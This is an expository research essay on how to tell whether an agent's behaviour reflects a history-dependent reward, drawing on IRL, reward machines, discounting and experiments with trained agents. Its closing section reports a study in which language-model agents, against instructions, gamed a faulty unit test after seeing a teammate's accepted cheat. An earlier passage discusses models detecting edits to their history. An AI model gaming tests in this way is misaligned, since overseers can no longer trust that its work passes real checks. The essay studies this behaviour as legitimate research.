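Suppose an agent in the corridor always gets a reward of 1 at Right and 0 at Left, but doesn't know this at first. To keep the arithmetic simple, let it ignore the future (γ = 0), start with both estimates at zero and use η = 0.5. Each visit to Right closes half the gap between its estimate and 1. At λ = 1/ln 19, it chooses Right with these probabilities:

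| Visits to Right so far | Estimated reward at Right | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 93% |
| many | close to 1 | close to 95% |

The reward never changes, but the agent acts differently at Middle after different histories, so a method that looks for negative examples will find them. An agent that knew the corridor perfectly but liked Right more after each visit, with a reward of 0, then 0.5, then 0.75 and so on, would act with exactly the same probabilities. The behaviour therefore fits a growing liking for Right as well as it fits growing knowledge of the corridor.

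Comparing early and late parts of the record can help show whether learning explains the dependence on history. In 1994 Tsitsiklis proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and the step size shrinks towards zero slowly enough, for instance as 1/t. Once the estimates have converged, a policy based on them is memoryless, so if the dependence persists late in the record, this kind of learning can't be the whole explanation. But with a constant step size and unpredictable rewards, the estimates never settle and recent luck keeps affecting the agent's choices. Even if the dependence fades, the agent may not have been learning, because an acquired taste may also stop growing.

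### Discounting that is not exponential

Experiments suggest that the way people and other animals discount future rewards is closer to hyperbolic than exponential. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by a constant factor γ for each step of delay, while hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can change its mind as time passes, even though its reward function stays the same.

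Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym example, using hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. Before buying, the agent values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it prefers the plan to going home, which is worth 0. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

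They distinguish three ways in which an agent might respond:

- A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step and assumes that it will follow it. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it never buys the membership.

Skalse and Abate prove that in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps, naïve and sophisticated agents can always act on a memoryless policy, but resolute agents sometimes cannot. Suppose some runs begin at the gym with a membership already bought. A resolute agent that starts there values exercising at −1 and goes home. If it instead bought the membership one step earlier, it still weighs the cost and benefit as it did at the start of the run. Exercising is then worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so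 it exercises. The agent acts differently in the two cases even though its state and reward are the same.

A reward machine that counts steps can reproduce this pattern, so fitting one would not show whether the reward or the discounting caused it. But a resolute agent's choices depend only on its state and the time that has passed. The alternating agent acts differently at Middle after histories of the same length, so this kind of discounting cannot explain its behaviour.

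Naïve agents cause a different error. Their behaviour passes the test for memorylessness, so a Markovian reward with ordinary discounting can explain it, but that reward may be wrong. Someone who buys gym memberships and never exercises would seem to enjoy buying memberships. Even knowing how the agent discounts would not remove all uncertainty about its reward. Skalse and Abate show that in nearly all such environments, some other reward explains the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the agent's discounting matches the exponential rule over the first step.

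### Mistakes and motives

Hyperbolic discounting is one of many ways an agent can depart from the soft-optimal rule. If the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its reward into actions, any reward could explain the agent's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward can explain any policy π when paired with the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. They state their results for memoryless policies but note that this is only for convenience, since the state can contain the whole history.

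For an agent that always alternates in the corridor, the possible pairs include:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for alternating | maximises reward |
| 1 for going back to the same end | minimises reward |
| zero | alternates whatever the reward is |
| 1 for eating | maximises reward, but wrongly believes that food is only ever at the end it did not visit last |

The last agent believes it is in the same product MDP as the hungry twin, but for this agent the rule about the food is false. Its reward is Markovian, and it uses memory because it mistakenly believes the rule.

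One might hope to choose between such pairs by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that explains a policy also generates it, by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
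2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "zero reward, and a planner that always produces this policy". Degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more instructions, so simplicity barely separates a reward from its opposite.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it must specify every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

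They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what agents want or how rational they are, which cannot be inferred from observation alone.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which is a conjecture. If a brain produces behaviour by planning for a goal, the shortest program for that behaviour may be that planner and that goal. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the same program plus a few instructions, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest. The reward for patrolling a grid is a small example, in which one parameter and a planning rule replaced a table of 192 probabilities. If the reasonable pair were ten bits shorter, it would be favoured by about 1,000 to 1. However, Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a different programming language can change program lengths by more than that.

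Even if simplicity can exclude the degenerate pairs, it is little help in deciding whether a reward depends on history. The alternating agent requires a two-row table of what happens after each visit to an end of the corridor. The table is equally long whether it describes the agent's reward, the food or the agent's beliefs about the food.

Another response is to add assumptions and try to learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because an agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises the opposite reward would behave identically in every task. They therefore also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward in some of the tasks.

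Shah and colleagues first trained a neural network, on tasks with known rewards, to predict the agent's policy from the environment and the reward. They then held the network fixed and searched for the reward that best explained the agent's behaviour in a new task. They tested this on simulated agents in small grids, including naïve and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters and agents that misjudged the risk of slipping. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the inferred rewards far more than learning the bias improved them. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

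An agent's mistake can even help the observer infer its reward, if the observer knows which mistake the agent makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so its choice doesn't show which reward it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

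## Experiments that separate the explanations

The alternating agent and the hungry agent produce identical records as long as nobody interferes with the food. An observer who can change the corridor, the agent's discount factor or the agent's past has a better chance of telling them apart, because explanations that fit the recorded behaviour equally well may predict different responses to the change.

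### A second discount factor or layout

A soft-optimal policy in one environment fits many rewards because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Changing where actions lead, or how much the future counts, separates the two. Cao and colleagues consider soft-optimal agents with the same reward on states and actions in two environments that differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree:

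λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)]

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing", which means that

w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)] for every s and a

holds only when w₁ or w₂ has the same value in every state. Each side is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour in one of the environments as it was. Under this condition, adding a constant is the only change that would go unnoticed in both.

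For an agent in the corridor with a Markovian reward and λ = 1, going right is worth x + γy more than going left, because both ends lead straight back to Middle. Here x is the extra reward for stepping right, and y is the extra reward for then leaving Right instead of Left. If the agent goes right 87% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 82% at γ = 0.5, the log odds are about 1.9 and 1.5. Then x + 0.9y = 1.9 and x + 0.5y = 1.5, so x = 1 and y = 1. With only the data at γ = 0.9, x = 1.9 and y = 0 would fit equally well.

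An observer can lower an agent's effective discount factor by ending runs at random, provided the agent knows this can happen. A 4/9 chance of ending after each step lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to an effective 0.5.

Observing the agent under two discount factors still doesn't show how much it likes being at the ends compared with being at Middle, since it spends every second step at Middle whatever it does. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition of Cao and colleagues into one that a computer can check: the matrix of the equations must have rank 2n − 1. For the corridor that is 5, but two versions of it give only four equations, one for each pair of cell and move, so at least three versions are necessary. They can't differ only in γ. A third version in which steps to the right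 fail half the time, leaving the agent at Middle, would be enough. The condition is easier to meet in environments with more choices. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them met it.

A reward that also depends on the next state, as a reward machine's does, can contain potential shaping that cancels in every layout as long as the discount factor γ stays the same. Only a change in γ can reveal this shaping. For the earlier coin-tossing agent, the bonus of 0.9 for alternating and the later penalty of 1 cancel at γ = 0.9, so its policy looks memoryless. At γ = 0.5 the penalty counts for only 0.5 at the moment of choice, so alternating is worth 0.4 more than going back. At λ = 1 the agent then alternates 60% of the time, which reveals that its reward depends on history.

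### Choosing the environments

An observer who has to estimate the policies from data can infer the wrong reward even when the rank condition holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 for being in state 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. In the second, one action in state 0 makes staying there more likely by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, yet the opposite reward, −1 for being in state 1, fits both policies almost perfectly. With β = 0.01, the agent takes that action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the opposite one. Telling these apart takes about 50,000 visits to state 0. An observer who inferred the opposite reward would predict the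 wrong behaviour in any environment where the agent had real control over the state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each environment leaves the reward free to vary in certain directions, and they measure the angles between one environment's free directions and the other's. The observer needs less data when these angles are larger.

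In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment for each new demonstration from a fixed list. It first takes the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then works out how strongly behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward that the data so far leave uncertain, and requests the next demonstration where the response is greatest.

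The tests used sets of 100 random mazes with three goal cells. Without its first phase, the method was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off all the goals. If such a maze is otherwise open, the agent wanders at random, which shows that all cells it can reach have the same reward.

*CRED* (2026) also chooses environments, but in each one it asks a person which of two trajectories they prefer. These comparisons can include trajectories the person would never have taken.

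Villin and colleagues assume a Markovian reward and look for the environment that best narrows it down. To find out whether an agent's reward is Markovian or depends on history, an observer would instead look for an environment where the best model of each kind predicts different behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

Under the theorem of Cao and colleagues, there may be no reward that explains both policies, so observing an agent in two environments can test whether its reward is Markovian. In one of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, an agent can move in four directions around a grid of 100 cells, with two different rates of slipping. The two policies have 600 free probabilities between them. A reward has 400 values, but adding the same constant to all of them changes neither policy, which leaves 399 to fit. The other 201 probabilities are predictions that could fail.

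The corridor allows a smaller test of the same kind. The first two discount factors gave x = 1 and y = 1. At γ = 0.7, going right must then be worth 1.7 more than going left, so the agent should go right 85% of the time.

A model of the policy alone has no reward to plan with, so it naturally predicts that the agent will carry on as before when the corridor changes. Such a change can therefore separate the alternating agent's reward machine from the rule "alternate with probability 95%", which no record from the original corridor can do. Suppose that steps to the right start to fail half the time, leaving the agent at Middle, and that the agent knows this. The rule still predicts that the agent will try to alternate 95% of the time after either end. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1/ln 19, the two-node machine predicts that the agent will try to go right 91% of the time after Left, but will go left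 only 86% of the time after Right. After Right, a mistaken step to the right now loses the agent less reward, because half the time it stays at Middle and can choose again at once.

If the machine is correct, its log-likelihood after 200 choices will be about 6 nats higher on average than the other model's. The observer has to fix both models before making the change, because a rule refitted afterwards with a separate probability for each end would match the 91% and 86% just as well.

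Economists draw the same distinction between "structural" models, which infer preferences, and "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little. Economists could hardly predict from past behaviour alone how people would respond to a large cut, so they estimated people's preferences and computed the response from them.

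A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the observer assumed the wrong kind of reward, because another reward that fits the first environment equally well might have predicted correctly. Villin and colleagues compared learned rewards with a policy copied from one environment. They measured the worst loss of value, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations:

| What the learner used | Training environments all very different | Training environments unevenly different |
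|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The reward fitted in a single environment did worse than the copied policy. A fair test therefore requires fitting the reward in several environments before predicting behaviour in another, or checking that all the rewards that fit would predict the same behaviour there.

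Rolland and colleagues give a condition for the second option and illustrate it with a grid in which wind pushes the agent. Observing agents under four different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other. But no number of environments is enough to determine the reward, because an agent that enjoys a north wind but can't influence it acts the same as one that doesn't care about the wind.

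### Querying the most informative histories

An observer can also choose which histories to ask about. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay extend their earlier constraint-solving method to an observer who doesn't know the labels. They add a variable for each state-label pair, which is true if the state has that label. Each negative example is now a pair of state sequences, and the solver looks for labels and node transitions that together send the two sequences in every pair to different nodes.

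Most long histories add nothing, so the active method starts from a shallow depth, where many machines still fit, and looks for the histories that would eliminate the most:

1. Draw a random sample of the machines that fit so far.
2. For each sampled machine, search at random for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same environment state and that this machine sends to the same node.
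3. For each pair, count how many sampled machines send the two histories to the same node and how many to different nodes. The pair's score is the smaller count.
4. Take the 250 pairs with the highest scores and compare the agent's action probabilities after the two histories in each pair.
5. Where the probabilities differ, add the pair as a negative example and run the solver again.
6. Repeat with longer histories until the remaining machines differ only in the names of their nodes and labels.

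A pair of histories scores highest when half the sampled machines put both histories in the same node and half put them in different nodes. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the machines that put them in the same node are wrong. If it acts the same way, no machine can be ruled out, because an agent may act alike in two different nodes. The search is therefore less efficient than twenty questions, in which either answer can remove half the possibilities.

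Shehab and colleagues tested the method in a 4×4 grid, on the earlier task of travelling between a pick-up and a drop-off point and on a task of patrolling four rooms in order.

| | Pick and drop | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Starting depth | 3 | 6 |
| Machines that fit at that depth | over 150,000 | 1,152 |
| Trials | 15 | 30 |
| Result with the larger sample | all converged by depth 12 (100 machines) | 96.6% converged by depth 13 (200 machines) |
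| Result with the smaller sample | converged by depth 18 (50 machines) | 83.3% converged by depth 13 (100 machines) |
| Result with random pairs | no useful pairs found by depth 20 | 378 machines left on average at depth 13 |

The pick and drop experiment kept only 10,000 of the initial machines. In both tasks, the machines left after convergence were renamed versions of the true machine, 12 for pick and drop and 36 for patrol.

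On the patrol task, using all histories up to depth 9 took two hours and produced 414 million negative examples, which filled about 25 gigabytes. The active method reached depth 13 in about half the time, with 292,000 negative examples in 0.15 gigabytes. It spent two thirds of that time solving the initial problem at depth 6.

The stopping rule can be too strict. In the corridor, a machine that also switches nodes at every Middle produces the same behaviour as the true one, so without the non-stuttering assumption the search would never end. Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping once all the remaining machines are policy-equivalent.

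The main assumption of these experiments is that the observer can look up the agent's exact action probabilities after any history. This is reasonable for a program that accepts any history as input. With an animal, the observer would have to wait for the history to occur. If an agent alternates 95% of the time, a particular sequence of ten choices with exactly five failures to alternate occurs only about once in four million runs. The observer could block one end of the corridor to force the agent along the required path, but the agent's history would then include moves it did not choose.

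### Moving the food

Even a complete set of answers about histories can't separate the alternator from the food-seeker, so the observer has to break the link between the agent's past and the position of the food. Suppose the agent has just visited Right and is back at Middle, so the food is at Left. The observer now moves it to Right, where the agent can see it. The food-seeker turns back to Right 95% of the time, while the alternator goes on to Left 95% of the time. A single trial therefore favours one explanation by 19 to 1, and three trials with the same result favour it by 6,859 to 1. These figures assume that the agent expects the food to follow its usual rule again afterwards.

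Moving the food doesn't identify the agent that can't see it and works out its position from memory. This agent would go on to Left, just like the alternator. Two further experiments help. In one, the observer leaves the food alone and reverses the agent's memory of the last end it visited. In the other, the observer moves the food and makes it visible to every agent from Middle. The table shows how often each agent turns back to the end it has just left:

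| Agent | Food moved | Memory reversed | Food moved and made visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to alternate | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Wants food and can see it | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Wants food and relies on memory | 5% | 95% | 95% |

A similar experiment could separate two explanations for why mice leave the water port after drinking. Drinking at the port normally reduces a mouse's thirst and restarts the port's delay at the same time, but an experimenter could give the mouse water somewhere else in the maze. If the mouse leaves the port because it is less thirsty, it should then stay away from the port. If it leaves only because it knows the port is empty, it should go there as usual.

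Researchers have also moved the goal to test whether a trained neural network pursues an object or a location, which is a different question from whether its reward depends on history. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that such a network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so testing a single layout can give a misleading answer.

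### When the tests fail

An agent that notices an edit may respond to the interference instead of to what changed. A food-seeker that sees somebody move the food might expect it to move again and stop relying on the food's current position. The observer can check for this with a sham edit, such as picking up the food and putting it back in the same place.

An agent may notice that its history has been edited, and this problem can already be measured in language models, whose history is text that an observer can rewrite. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat-trained models are much less certain what to write next after another model's text than after their own. One model could also report that somebody else had written the start of its answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when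 asked, detected inserted text that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases. It also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the text as foreign, so an edit may fail even if the agent doesn't report it.

Resistance to an edited history is hard to interpret. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents in a simulated stock market the trajectories of weaker agents that had strayed from their goal. Most models often strayed too, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. GPT-5.1's goal may not depend on its history, or it may have treated the inherited history as another agent's.

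The observer may also not know which hidden fact to change, such as the location of food. They can still test whether the corridor itself carries information about the past by removing the agent after it has visited an end and placing a new agent of the same kind at Middle. If the new agent's choice depends on where the first one went, something in the corridor has changed. If it doesn't, the first agent was probably relying on its own memory, but the test doesn't show whether it used that memory because its reward depends on history or because the memory informed its beliefs about the food.

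Finally, two explanations may predict the same behaviour in every environment that the observer can create. Villin and colleagues split the error in a new environment into one part that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and another that doesn't. The second part comes from aspects of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any available environment. If the food were in a sealed feeder, for example, the observer could still lengthen the corridor or make steps fail, but the alternator and the hungry twin would respond identically to every such change.

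## Evidence from trained reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

Most tests of reward-machine inference use agents with policies calculated from a known reward, such as the grid-world robots in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. These tests check that a method can recover the reward behind the behaviour, but we learn little from them about trained neural networks, because a network may learn only part of the behaviour that its reward favours, or the right behaviour for a different goal.

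No study published by December 2026 appears to have fitted both a Markovian and a history-dependent reward to a trained network's behaviour and compared the fits. Shehab and colleagues applied their constraint-solving method to a trained robot arm, but only to recover a task they had set. The closest other work covers how training rewards relate to behaviour, what information trained networks retain, and which rewards explain the output of language models.

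### Training rewards and the behaviour they produce

Researchers who train an agent know its training reward, so they can check whether its behaviour depends on history in the same way as the reward does. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 cells. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it and must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its reward at each step depends on its current health, food, drink and energy. The reward is 0.5 when all four are above half their maximum and 0.3 when one is below.

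Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents on a Markovian reward, yet the agents' choices depended on the past. The researchers used a regression to predict, 50 steps before an agent ate, which food patch it would return to. Agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. When the researchers removed the network's recurrent memory, performance fell sharply. They froze the network's weights during these tests, so further training can't explain why choices depended on the past.

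The landscape can make the agent's behaviour depend on history. Food runs out where the agent eats and grows back later, usually out of the agent's sight, so the agent has to remember where it has eaten. An observer who recorded only the agent's position would probably find that a reward machine with a memory of recent meals fits the behaviour better than a Markovian reward, although the training reward depended only on the agent's current condition.

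The reverse can also happen. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used a history-dependent reward to train agents that choose at random. They wanted agents with no preference about when they shut down. Each agent goes through a series of identical small grids, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. A coin of value c earns

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

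where i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

With two possible lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second run gets 0.95 times c/m, while one that switches gets 1.05 times c/m. An agent with a memory could therefore do well by alternating, as in the corridor. But these agents can't observe or remember their earlier choices, so the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability.

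In new grids, networks trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, on a scale where a fair coin toss between two lengths scores 1. A language model choosing among written options scored 0.96, equivalent to a split of about 62 to 38. The agents can't remember earlier runs, so their choices can't depend on them. A Markovian reward that values both lengths about equally therefore explains their behaviour, and no analysis of their trajectories would reveal that the training reward depended on history.

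### When the learned goal differs from the training goal

An algorithm uses a training reward to adjust a network, whereas an inferred reward is an observer's model of what the finished network does. The two can differ because several goals may lead to similar behaviour in the training environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) demonstrates this in randomly generated grids, where agents trained for high average reward learned to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. Training that concentrated on environments where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return was more robust.

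*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) documents a case in which agents kept an earlier goal after further training. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage with its own goal object. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

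After the second training stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't include them. The reward from the latest stage therefore doesn't fully describe what these agents pursue.

Brown and Young also fitted the soft-optimal choice rule, giving each object a fixed score for each agent. This score amounts to a Markovian reward for reaching the object. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fit.

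This comes close to fitting a Markovian reward to many trained networks, but it is a weak test of whether history matters. Each episode ended when the agent reached an object, so there was little history for a choice to depend on, and Brown and Young didn't fit a history-dependent alternative. Their accuracy measure also doesn't capture how strong a preference is, so a prediction of 51% counts as correct even if the agent chose that object 99% of the time.

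These agents' goals depend on their training history, but that doesn't make their rewards history-dependent. Training changes the network's weights, and once training stops, the agent may act on a fixed Markovian reward.

### What a network remembers

A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers that can change at every step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn this memory into a finite machine in four steps:

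1. Train small networks to compress each memory and each observation into a few units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the originals from them.
2. Insert these compressors into the policy network. If it performs worse, retrain it to match its original action probabilities.
3. Run the network and record which compressed memory follows each combination of memory and observation.
4. Merge memories that lead to the same behaviour.

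The method recovered the correct machines in artificial tasks where the researchers knew them. In the video game Pong, a policy with only three memory states and ten kinds of observation played perfectly.

The result is a Moore machine, whose nodes output actions, whereas a reward machine outputs rewards. The Moore machine is therefore a compact model of the policy alone. In the corridor, an agent that wants to alternate would have the same Moore machine as one that remembers where food must be.

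A Moore machine can have several nodes even if the policy it represents doesn't use memory. The node alone determines the action, so a memoryless policy that uses three actions needs three nodes. The policy uses memory only if the same observation can lead to different nodes, depending on the previous node. Koul and colleagues found that in some Atari games the network made no meaningful use of its memory, while in others it made no meaningful use of its observations.

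Later papers extract and simplify these machines differently. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, warn that merging can combine states with different meanings, and they simplify the machine in ways that preserve the policy's main decision points. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a machine to the network's decisions on sampled trajectories so that engineers can verify the policy. Both approaches describe how a network chooses its actions, but they don't identify which reward would explain those actions.

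A network that receives a history-dependent reward may not learn the memory it needs. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks on tasks defined by a hidden automaton. At each step, the agent or chance, with equal probability, picks a symbol that moves the automaton to its next node. The agent sees the symbols but not the node. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting node, for instance after a sequence with an even number of 1s.

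Allchin then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the automaton's current node from the network's internal activity. In 103 of the 153 random automata tested, no symbol takes two different nodes to the same next node, so no symbol erases the effect of earlier ones. The probe failed for 86 of these, although networks of the same kind could represent the node when trained to predict it directly. It failed for 20 of the other 50. The corridor's machine is of the easier type, because the label Left always leads to "last end was Left".

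Most networks that failed the probe also earned little reward, but low reward alone doesn't show that a network lacks the memory. In one task, the probe could decode the node well, yet the agent earned only 41% of the best possible return. An observer who saw only behaviour couldn't tell whether such an agent had lost track of the node or had tracked it but acted badly.

To test whether a network uses the information the probe finds, Allchin edited the network's activity to represent a different node. In one task, these edits changed the preferred action as predicted in 4–47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4–7% for random edits of the same size. Such edits, like reversing the corridor agent's memory, can show that an agent acts on its memory, but not whether its goal depends on history.

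### Choosing a state for a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers who train it with reinforcement learning usually define the state as the prompt and all the text so far. Under that definition, every reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, because two different histories can never end in the same state. To test whether the reward depends on history, an observer must first choose a coarser state that different histories can share.

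Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, suggest coarser states for several tasks. The state would be the current code and relevant execution logs for debugging, the results established so far for a mathematical proof, and the latest draft for revising a text.

In work aimed at making training more effective, researchers trained the same small model on logic puzzles, giving it either its past moves or the current position. With the current position instead of past moves, accuracy rose from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, and from 92.3% to 97.1% on Sudoku. These results show that a compact state can contain what a model needs to solve a task, but not which reward a model acts on when it can see its whole history.

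For a coding agent, the observer's description of the state should include the current contents of the repository and anything else that affects what happens next, such as the user's instructions, running programs and the remaining budget. Suppose a database is down and the agent has already seen a command fail because of it. If the observer's state leaves out the database, the agent's reluctance to repeat the command will look like a history-dependent preference.

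An observer can compare two histories that leave a repository in the same state. In one, the agent writes a function directly. In the other, it writes a test, sees the function fail, fixes the function and deletes the test. If the agent's next edit differs between the two, its policy depends on history as well as the repository's current state. It may still have the same goal in both cases, because the failed test could have taught it where errors are likely.

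### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the original ones and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84.15% and 88.52%.

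The researchers define the state as the prompt and the text so far, but the reward they fit scores a complete output. That reward could therefore depend on a pattern within the output, such as an insult followed by an apology. They didn't test whether the model's reward for the same output would change with what happened before it.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat each response as a single decision. The prompt is the state, the whole completion is the action, and the reward depends only on the completion. For each prompt, they compare a completion from the trained model with one from the original model. They model the probability that the trained model's completion is preferred with the soft-optimal choice rule for two options, using rewards in place of action values. They infer a range of plausible rewards and narrow it over five rounds of data.

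Bou and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by using them to train the original model. The model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by producing repetitive or broken text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original training reward did, which is good evidence that they are useful for training. But more data only narrow the range of rewards within the assumed form, so they can't show that the form is wrong. Each response is a single decision, so there is no earlier state or action for the reward to depend on.

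Newer work covers longer sequences of decisions. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for every token in a model's reasoning from expert examples, again with all the text so far as the state. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) learns a reward from better and worse trajectories of language-model agents. This reward is defined on the states and actions of a separate model of the task, called a "digital-twin" MDP.

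| Work | State | What the fitted reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | prompt and text so far | complete output |
| Bou and colleagues | prompt | complete output |
| *rePIRL* | prompt and text so far | state and next token |
| *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* | state in the digital-twin MDP | state and action |

None of these designs tests whether a reward depends on history beyond the chosen state. The digital-twin approach is the closest to suitable for such a test, because a separate task model could let different conversations lead to the same state. An observer would also have to fit a reward with memory over those states and compare it with the state-only reward on new trajectories.

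### Agents that see a teammate cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a language model's actions can depend on what came before. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by making it return the wrong answer the test required.

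Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their submitted code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The first cheats in these teams arose without intervention, perhaps on problems where cheating was especially easy or tempting. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained:

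| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

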